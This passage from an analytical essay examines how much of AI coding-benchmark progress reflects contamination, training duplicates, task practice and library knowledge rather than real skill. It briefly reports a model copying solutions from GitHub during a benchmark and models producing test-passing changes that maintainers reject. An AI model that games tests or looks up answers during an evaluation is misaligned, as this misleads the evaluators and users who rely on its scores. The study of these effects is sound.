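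Some task descriptions also contain the answer. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful fixes. Old and new models can both read these solutions, so they raise scores but explain little of the gain between models.

### What happened on the replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The reason this time was broken tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that they made up about 30% of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

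*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. It also cut off internet access, because one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351, or about two-thirds. It had looked the answers up during the test, not remembered them from training, but the result illustrates that the share of tasks on which a model has the answer can greatly overstate how much its score depends on having it.

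119 of the repairs mainly added a requirement that the hidden tests enforced but the task hadn't stated, so a model no longer needs to have seen the tests to know about it. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, so memorized details of the tests can't explain much of that score. Memorized fixes might still explain some of it.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing tests and reorganising code, also provides some direct evidence against copying. It compares models' successful answers with human reference answers. In the passing test suites written by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, only about 10% of the added lines matched. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain these successes, though a model could remember the idea behind an answer and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs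 of memorisation and excludes flagged tasks from its headline scores.

### Familiar tasks in disguise

Researchers can measure the benefit of familiarity more directly by disguising tasks and seeing how far scores fall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this to SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed each project's files, functions and classes (the class `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Where they altered code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

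The success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. The names of outside libraries stayed the same, so poorer knowledge of those libraries can't account for the fall.

Disguised code might just be harder to work with. Chen and colleagues checked this with tasks from March 2026, created after the models' release. The same disguise made agents do more work on these tasks but didn't lower their success rate. This answers the objection well, and better than difficulty ratings would, because it compares each task with a disguised version of itself.

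The experiment can't distinguish between memory of particular fixes and general familiarity with the projects, because renaming would hurt performance in both cases. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went on exploring the code, which is what we would expect if they knew projects like Django well but could no longer rely on the familiar names. In a separate memory test, human experts revealed each task description a little at a time and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks and recalled actual code or test details on more than 18%, so both kinds of memory probably contributed.

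Disguising the tasks can also lower scores without shrinking the gain from one model to the next. If an old and a new model each lost ten points, the gap between them would stay the same. Chen and colleagues didn't set out to compare successive generations, so their result shows that exposure raises scores, but not how much of the progress it explains.

Other rewording tests give mixed results. Jo and colleagues found that a model often failed when they rephrased a problem without changing its meaning. *Reveree* (2026) covers security puzzles in which an agent analyses a finished program to find a hidden string of text. On one set, models could recall some answers from the descriptions alone, yet renaming and paraphrasing the puzzles changed success rates by at most 5 points. On both sets tested, models still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before the changes. Some of the failures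 would have happened anyway, because the comparison used only puzzles that a model had already solved once, and results vary between attempts.

*UniCode* (2025) made 132 new problems from older ones in the benchmark LiveCodeBench that models had solved well. All the models did much worse on the new problems, and they often solved the original problem instead. The lower scores could mean that the new problems were harder, but answering the old question is a clear sign that the models relied on a familiar pattern.

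### Duplicates in different words

A developer who removes every copy of a test from the training data may still leave many semantic duplicates. To find out how common they are, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training data for Olmo 3, whose training data is public (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026).

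The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieve the training texts closest to each test item. They then used a language model to judge which matches in a sample were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The best of the standard filters removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

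These figures depend on a broad definition of exposure, which counts a training item if it contains the same task as the test, a more general one, or the key insight. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain many such functions. Training on them is arguably practice rather than advance access to the test.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how duplicates affect a model by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MBPP. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on that half, 7.2 points on the other half and 11.7 points on a separate benchmark, HumanEval. Training on exact copies instead raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and only 2.4 points on the other. The model seems to have learned particular answers from the copies and something more general about writing short functions from the reworded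 versions.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that doesn't involve coding and has no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. To match that rate, they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR questions than models fine-tuned without the duplicates.

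This is good evidence that duplicates of some questions can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial training. The number of duplicates per question was realistic, but MuSR duplicates made up one in 20 training examples, and the training was short and used small models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates helped little or not at all, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

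Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that some of the progress on reasoning benchmarks reflects a growing number of duplicates, since training datasets are thousands of times larger than in 2020. But they searched only one model's training data, so they couldn't check whether newer models have seen more duplicates than older ones.

### Practice at the type of task

A model can also gain from practising a benchmark's type of task without seeing any of its questions, even reworded ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimated the size of this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level maths problems.

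Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers first had to separate its effect from the effect of release date. They fitted this regression:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- $C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining.
- $c$ is the value of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing.
- $\alpha$ is how much accuracy rises with each further unit of $\log C$.
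- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing.

If an old and a new model used the same amount of pretraining computation, every term on the right is equal except $\theta N$, so the formula predicts that the new model will score $\theta$ higher. The researchers estimated $\theta$ at about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They chose November 2023 as the dividing date because developers' reports began around then to describe practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to pretraining data. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings.

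They then trained every model on the same additional data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately reproduced the lead using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the practice material, and the copies then outperformed the original models by about as much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones. This lead also disappeared after they fine-tuned both groups further on practice material.

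They also tested whether newer models had memorised questions or learned the multiple-choice format. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer's text the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

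To measure the effect on progress, the researchers plotted the best accuracy available at each level of computation, before and after November 2023. When the models had equal practice, the improvement between the two curves was a sixth as large as it first appeared. The comparison holds computation constant, so the correction doesn't remove gains from developers using far more computation to train models.

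Neither MMLU nor GSM8K tests coding, and all the models date from before 2025. But the programming exercises that developers train models on after pretraining resemble most coding benchmarks, since both have automatic tests. Coding scores are therefore likely to show a similar effect, though its size could be quite different.

### Whether equal practice teaches real skill

Training on 600,000 maths examples might teach a model maths. If the older models caught up because they learned something useful, the newer models' lead was a real difference in skill, which equal training then removed. The change of format on ARC and HellaSwag answers this objection well for multiple-choice tests, because the questions stayed the same. There was no equivalent check for GSM8K, where the lead was largest.

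*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) used less teaching. Its method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The model first practises on one problem with a known answer. It then tries each benchmark question many times without seeing the correct answer, and is rewarded whenever it gives its own most common answer.

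They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but after the extra practice the gap nearly vanished. The model had seen only one correct answer, so it is unlikely to have learned much new maths. To check that it hadn't just adapted to those questions, Wang and Heckel had models practise on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

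DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel think that this kind of training can improve reasoning itself. If so, their method can leave some real differences in place, which makes the loss of the other leads more convincing. However, they tested fairly small models on maths, where answers are easier to compare because each one is a number. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a coding version would need to compare what the programs do.

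In coding, whether practice counts as skill also depends on what the user needs. Many programmers spend much of their time fixing issues, and a model that has practised on thousands of them may both score higher on SWE-bench and help those programmers more. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that developers may reasonably try to include every common task in training. But the same model could be much less help with quite different work, such as designing a new system or maintaining private code with unusual conventions.

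## The case that models have become better problem solvers

Developers sometimes release several models whose training data ends on the same date. The later models in such a group usually write much better code than the earlier ones, which suggests that newer library coverage doesn't explain most of the progress between models.

### Models with the same knowledge cutoff

Google and OpenAI have both reused knowledge cutoffs across models. Google's *Gemini models* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the same cutoff for that model, which came out more than a year after that date. OpenAI's model list gives October 2023 for GPT-4.5, the same cutoff as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and 1 June 2024 for GPT-4.1. *OpenAI's new o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 models*, a page from the software company Orq, lists o3 with the same cutoff as GPT-4.1.

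The table adds the scores that the two developers reported on SWE-bench Verified.

| Stated cutoff | Model | Released | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4o (later version) | November 2024 | 33.2 |
| October 2023 | o3-mini | January 2025 | 49.3 |
| October 2023 | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 38.0 |
| June 2024 | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 54.6 |
| June 2024 | o3 | April 2025 | 69.1 |
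| January 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.6 |
| January 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.2 |
| January 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 80.6 |

Google's score rose by 21 points in eight months with no change in the stated training cutoff. GPT-4.1 and o3 are an even closer comparison, because OpenAI released them two days apart. The main known difference is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, a reasoning model, to work through a problem at length before answering. o3 scored 14.5 points higher. Neither newer data nor greater size can explain why o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 11 points above GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest and most expensive model at the time.

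Some of these models could still have seen newer code in the later stages of training, because developers can apparently add newer data when they adapt an existing model. Google lists a cutoff of June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image but January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI lists June 2024 for a speech version of GPT-4o mini but October 2023 for the main one. Their lists also contain mistakes, such as OpenAI's cutoff of December 2023 for a version of GPT-4 that it released in March 2023.

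Newer data probably wouldn't have helped much with this benchmark, though, because the SWE-bench tasks date from 2023 or earlier and use the project versions of that time. If Gemini 3 Pro trained on some code from late 2025, most of it would have been for versions that the tasks don't use. So the table can't show that coverage matters little on tasks with current libraries. Tests of interface knowledge are more informative about those tasks, and they showed little change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1.

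Test exposure is harder to rule out. Two models with the same cutoff may have had very different amounts of training on software repair, and the later one may have seen more of the published fixes. Scores also depend on the test set-up. OpenAI published a score of 48.9% for o1, another model with the October 2023 cutoff, and reported 41.0% a few months later. Differences in set-up may therefore account for a gap of 4 or 5 points in the table, but gaps of 15 or 20 points are hard to explain that way. The same-cutoff comparisons are strong evidence against coverage as the main cause of these gains, but much weaker evidence against exposure.

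### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then fit a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

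In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

A simple model shows why library coverage is unlikely to explain much of this. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour of human work. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its 50% horizon is

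$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If a share $s$ of those mistakes comes from missing library knowledge, and newer data removes them all, the horizon grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Removing half of all fatal mistakes would only double it. For a 27-fold increase, missing library knowledge would have to cause 96% of the mistakes. The real increase is uncertain because the two figures come from different tasks, but even a 12-fold increase would require 92%. An agent can also run its code and look up functions, so a missing function name should seldom be fatal. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

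The time horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, estimates that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The second model came out only two and a half months after the first, which left programmers very little time to write new library code. But the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could be very small or very large.

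METR's time horizon trend is steadier than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with various allowances for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

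Growth was slower before 2024, at roughly threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the acceleration to developers spending much more on reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

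This pattern fits a real improvement in problem solving, but it also fits the previous section's argument about practice, since reinforcement learning is practice at tasks with checkable answers. Some of METR's newer tests depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the improvement is uneven, and a programmer's vaguer tasks may have benefited less than the ones METR can check automatically.

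### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Practice can't give a model an answer that nobody has found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer checks described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed it.

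Claude must have needed to know Mathlib, Lean's large and changing library, well to write valid code. But neither Mathlib's documentation nor anything else in the training data contained a proof of an open problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end, so the achievement isn't the model's alone. Still, mathematicians could have guided earlier models in the same way, and the problem had stayed open.

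The time horizons and the proof show that models have become better at solving problems, but they don't show how much better in everyday coding. Lean reports every invalid step, so a model can try an idea, find the error and try again until the computing budget runs out. A programmer adding a feature to a company's billing system has no check that exact, since the requirements may be vague and the tests may miss an important case.

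### Gains in ordinary work

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment closer to ordinary work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

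Random assignment makes it unlikely that more skilled participants caused the difference, but the experiment doesn't identify what made Fable 5 more helpful. Fine-tuning scripts usually depend on machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, which change quickly. A model that knew their newest functions could have found a faster method without reasoning any better. The experiment also tested only one task, so the speed-up could be very different on other work.

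Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do at work. Naam compared projections based on METR's horizons with data on the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap may come from the projections, which convert scores on other benchmarks into METR horizons. According to OpenAI's data, its agents still improved quickly from this lower level. In March 2026, they completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%.

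Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model can fall short of a high standard and still be much better than its predecessor, but this result is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job.

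### Tools that are too new for the training data

Programmers have long worried that models would favour old and popular libraries. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* that this was clearly true a couple of years earlier but no longer matched his experience. He reported excellent results with tools he had only just written. He first had the agent run each tool's help command, so it read the instructions before beginning the task.

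Willison also found that agents work well in existing projects whose libraries are private or too new for the training data. The agent reads enough of the project's code to learn how to use a library, then runs and corrects its own code. He credits the amount of text that newer models can take in at once and the software that runs the model as an agent. Some of this improvement therefore comes from that software, which might also help an older model.

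This is one expert's experience, partly with tools that he designed and could explain well, and he didn't run the same tasks on older models. Experiments with invented libraries can provide a stricter test. But his account suggests that library coverage matters less than it used to. A model that had to write code from memory in 2023 would fail if it didn't know a function, whereas an agent in 2026 can look the function up. If so, coverage could explain a good deal of the improvement users noticed between early models and much less of the improvement they notice now.

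A model that can use a new tool won't necessarily suggest it. Willison treats this as a separate issue and cites a study by Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati, who prompted the coding agent Claude Code more than 2,000 times. The agent strongly preferred writing its own code to adopting an outside product. When it did choose a product, it often picked the same one. GitHub Actions for automated builds, Stripe for payments and shadcn/ui for interface components each had a near-monopoly in its category.

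Someone who names the library they want may therefore hardly notice a gap in the model's training data, while someone who asks for a recommendation may never hear of the newer option. Some toolmakers now publish instruction files, known as skills, to help agents use their products. Willison gives examples from Remotion, Supabase, Vercel and Prisma. These files won't help a user who doesn't know the tool exists.

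### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

The most direct challenge to the idea that models keep getting better at programming is a code review study by METR (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

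The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points lower than their automated test scores. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

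METR then converted both sets of results into time horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

Some readers concluded that models had not become better programmers since early 2025. Merge rates look flat after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and if you leave out one model at a time and predict its merge rate from the others, a flat line does slightly better than a rising one.

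With five models, that check can't distinguish between no progress and moderate progress. A flat line has only one number to estimate, so it often scores best when data is scarce and noisy. METR itself treats the trend as weak evidence. It estimated that merge rates improved 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

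The reasons for rejection also show progress that merge rates don't measure. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected changes worked and fell short only on code quality, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had more often failed the tests. A programmer would much rather tidy up a working fix than start again, so Opus 4 was probably the more useful model.

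The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Many programmers reported a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 soon afterwards, but people had made similar claims throughout 2025, and only a new round of reviews could show whether merge rates rose this time.

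Outdated library calls can't explain much of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, because every change the maintainers rejected had already run and passed the tests. The maintainers complained about style, damage to other parts of the project, and fixes that didn't solve the problem. Training that rewards a model for passing tests could produce this result. The study is therefore a reason to suspect that benchmark gains overstate improvements in problem solving, but it isn't evidence that those gains come from newer training data about libraries.

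### Whether knowing libraries is part of programming ability

So far, problem-solving gain has meant what remains after subtracting coverage and exposure. Someone could object that coverage shouldn't be subtracted, since an employer hiring a programmer would count knowledge of current tools as part of the person's ability. A model also learns to reason from its training data, so it may seem arbitrary to count reasoning as ability but knowledge of tools as mere information.

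Knowledge of a library helps only with programs that use it, goes out of date, and is easy to supply in a prompt, while skill at finding the cause of a bug carries over to libraries that don't exist yet. Whether to count library knowledge depends on what someone wants to learn from a score.

Knowledge of recent libraries should count when choosing a product, because a correct function call is just as useful whether the model remembered it or worked it out. But the benchmark needs to have about the same mix of libraries as the user's own work. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks with recent interfaces and 60% of all others, while model B solves 40% and 66%. For someone with recent interfaces in a tenth of their tasks, B is slightly better, at 63.4% to 61%. If half their tasks involve recent interfaces, A is better, at 65% to 53%. A single overall score therefore can't identify the better model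 for both users. If the agent can read the documentation, A's advantage on recent interfaces may mostly disappear.

Forecasting how much work models will soon do on their own is different, because gains from knowing newer libraries don't add up in the same way. Suppose every model's knowledge of libraries is 18 months out of date at release. A 2026 model will do better than a 2024 model on a fixed 2024 benchmark partly because it has caught up with the libraries in the test, but on new tasks collected in 2026 it will be 18 months behind again. Each release makes up for the changes since the last one, so this part of the gain can continue for years without models becoming any more independent, and a forecaster who extends the whole trend will overestimate how much they can do on their own.

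Forecasts also need a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so nobody can tell from a score alone whether a new model is a large or a small advance. The problem applies even to time horizons, which are measured in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, the same number of points from coverage could represent very different amounts of progress on two benchmarks.

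Researchers comparing training methods usually need to keep library coverage out of the result. If a team tries a new kind of reinforcement learning on a model with newer pretraining data, it can't tell from a higher score whether the method worked. The team should train two copies of the same model on data from the same period and change only the method. The pairs with equal cutoffs are a rough substitute, since outsiders can't check what else the developer changed. But if the team is testing a better way to collect recent documentation, better library coverage is the goal, and removing it from the score would make a successful method look useless.

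## Do newer models gain more on changed interfaces than on unchanged ones?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on older data, but they can compare how it does on library functions that maintainers have added or altered and on functions that have stayed the same for years. Newer training data should help most with the first group, while better general ability should help with both. If a new model improves much more on the changed functions than on the unchanged ones, newer library data is a likely reason.

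Suppose an old model gets 80% of unchanged functions and 60% of changed ones right, and a new model gets 85% and 75%. The 5-point rise on unchanged functions estimates the gain from improvements that help with both kinds. Subtracting it from the 15-point rise on changed functions leaves 10 points to attribute to newer library data. Economists and epidemiologists call this method difference-in-differences.

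The subtraction works only if both groups would have improved equally without the newer data. This assumption, known as parallel trends, could easily fail here. Programmers keep writing code with old functions, so newer data also adds examples of those, and the subtraction removes part of the effect we want to measure. Changed functions also start from lower scores, so they have more room to improve for any reason.

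### How LibEvoBench sorts functions and tests models

The largest comparison of this kind is LibEvoBench, a June 2026 benchmark by Cipollone and colleagues. It covers ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. LibEvoBench counts a function as present in a version only if it appears both in the official documentation index and in a program's listing of the installed library's contents. The documentation alone would have been misleading, because `torch.Size` existed from PyTorch's earliest releases but didn't appear there until July 2024. Using both sources left only 3.4% of cases unresolved.

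A function counts as evolving if maintainers added, removed or altered it in any version covered, and it keeps that label in every version. A function added in the second of ten versions and never changed again still counts as evolving in the tenth, which means many evolving functions weren't new to any of the models. A function that kept its parameters but changed its behaviour counts as stable, although models found such changes especially hard in the Rust tests.

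The benchmark has about 124,000 items in three tasks. In API calling, the model fills a gap in code from a public repository that pins a library version. In one item, a training script prints "Compiling model ..." and continues with `model = torch.` and a gap, and the right answer is `torch.compile`. In API identification, the model gets a module, a version and a description, and names the function. For example, the answer for "inverse fast Hankel transform" in `scipy.fft` is `ifht`. In signature recall, the model gets a function's name and a version, and writes out the parameters from memory.

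Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models: five from OpenAI, three from Google, two from Anthropic and three sizes of Qwen3.5. They didn't let the models reason at length before answering, because they wanted to measure what models remember. Answers to the first two tasks had to match the function's exact name, so another function that would do the same job counted as wrong.

The leaderboard ranks models by a combined score that rewards doing well on both stable and evolving functions and penalises inconsistency between versions. GPT-5.4 came first. The separate scores for stable and evolving functions are more useful here.

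### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

The biggest jump between successive OpenAI models in the test came with GPT-5.4. Its stated knowledge cutoff is 31 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4*, eleven months after the date in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*. The stable score rose from 83.8 to 92.0 and the evolving score from 71.6 to 86.4, so the difference-in-differences is

$$(86.4 - 71.6) - (92.0 - 83.8) = 14.8 - 8.2 = 6.6$$

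Evolving functions gained 6.6 points more, as the coverage explanation predicts. The same results look quite different as error rates.

| Functions | GPT-5.1 errors (%) | GPT-5.4 errors (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 16.2 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Evolving | 28.4 | 13.6 | 52% |

GPT-5.4 made about half as many errors on both stable and evolving functions. If the error rate on evolving functions had fallen in the same proportion as the rate on stable ones, it would have been 14.0%. It was 13.6%, so the extra gain by this measure was 0.4 points, which is close to zero.

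### Why the choice of scale decides the answer

Difference-in-differences always has this problem when the two groups start at different levels. Renson and Westreich (2025) explain in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* that two groups that follow parallel trends on one scale usually don't on another, and that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale. The table shows how much the answer varies for GPT-5.4. Each row is based on a different assumption about how evolving scores would have changed without newer library data.

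| Assumed change in both groups | Predicted evolving score | Extra gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise in points | 79.8 | 6.6 |
| Same percentage rise in correct answers | 78.6 | 7.8 |
| Same percentage fall in errors | 86.0 | 0.4 |
| Same multiple of the odds of being correct | 84.9 | 1.5 |

Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) describes an imaginary memory experiment in which some people study a word list five times and others study it once, and both groups' recall falls by the same amount over two days. If recall rises along an S-shaped curve with the information stored in memory, the group that studied more has lost more information. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that scores with a maximum are prone to this problem. Scores on the stable functions here began much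 closer to 100.

If a new model improved on evolving functions and got worse on stable ones, the gain on evolving functions would be larger on any scale. GPT-5.4 improved on both, so which gain is larger can depend on the scale.

The econometrics paper *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) advises researchers to justify the particular scale they use, and that advice applies here. The paper also shows that if each outcome is a simple pass or fail and parallel trends hold for the averages, they also hold after any change to the individual scores, such as giving 10 points for a pass instead of 1. This result doesn't cover comparisons of percentage falls in error rates, because those rescale a whole group's error rate rather than the individual scores.

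The argument for comparing gains in percentage points assumes that GPT-5.1 makes ordinary mistakes equally often on stable and evolving functions. It gets 16.2% of stable items wrong, so the other 12.2 points of its evolving errors would occur because it never properly learned the changed interfaces. Better general ability would cut the ordinary mistakes to 8.0% and leave the other errors alone, so evolving errors would fall only to 20.2%. They fell to 13.6%, so under this assumption newer data must have removed the further 6.6 points.

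The percentage scale is right if better general ability reduces both kinds of error by the same proportion. A better model might learn a function from three examples where an older one needed thirty, or guess an unfamiliar name from the library's naming conventions, and so could halve both kinds of error without newer training data.

### Models that improved without a later cutoff

Two other comparisons in the leaderboard help to choose between these views, because the models in each have training data of the same stated age. The first is between the three Qwen3.5 models, which share their training data but differ in size. The second is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which have the same stated cutoff.

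| Comparison | Stated cutoff | Extra gain on evolving functions (points) | Stable errors removed | Evolving errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B to 397B | same data | −2.7 | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash | unchanged | 2.5 | 34% | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 11 months later | 6.6 | 51% | 52% |

In the first two rows, evolving errors fell by a smaller share than stable ones, so general improvement doesn't seem to reduce the two kinds of error equally. For GPT-5.4, both fell by the same share, which suggests that something gave it extra help with evolving functions. If its general improvement had worked as it did for Gemini or Qwen, evolving errors would have fallen by roughly 43% or 35%, and the extra help would account for about 2.5 or 5 points. These rough estimates come from only two comparisons, but they are more believable than 0.4 or 6.6.

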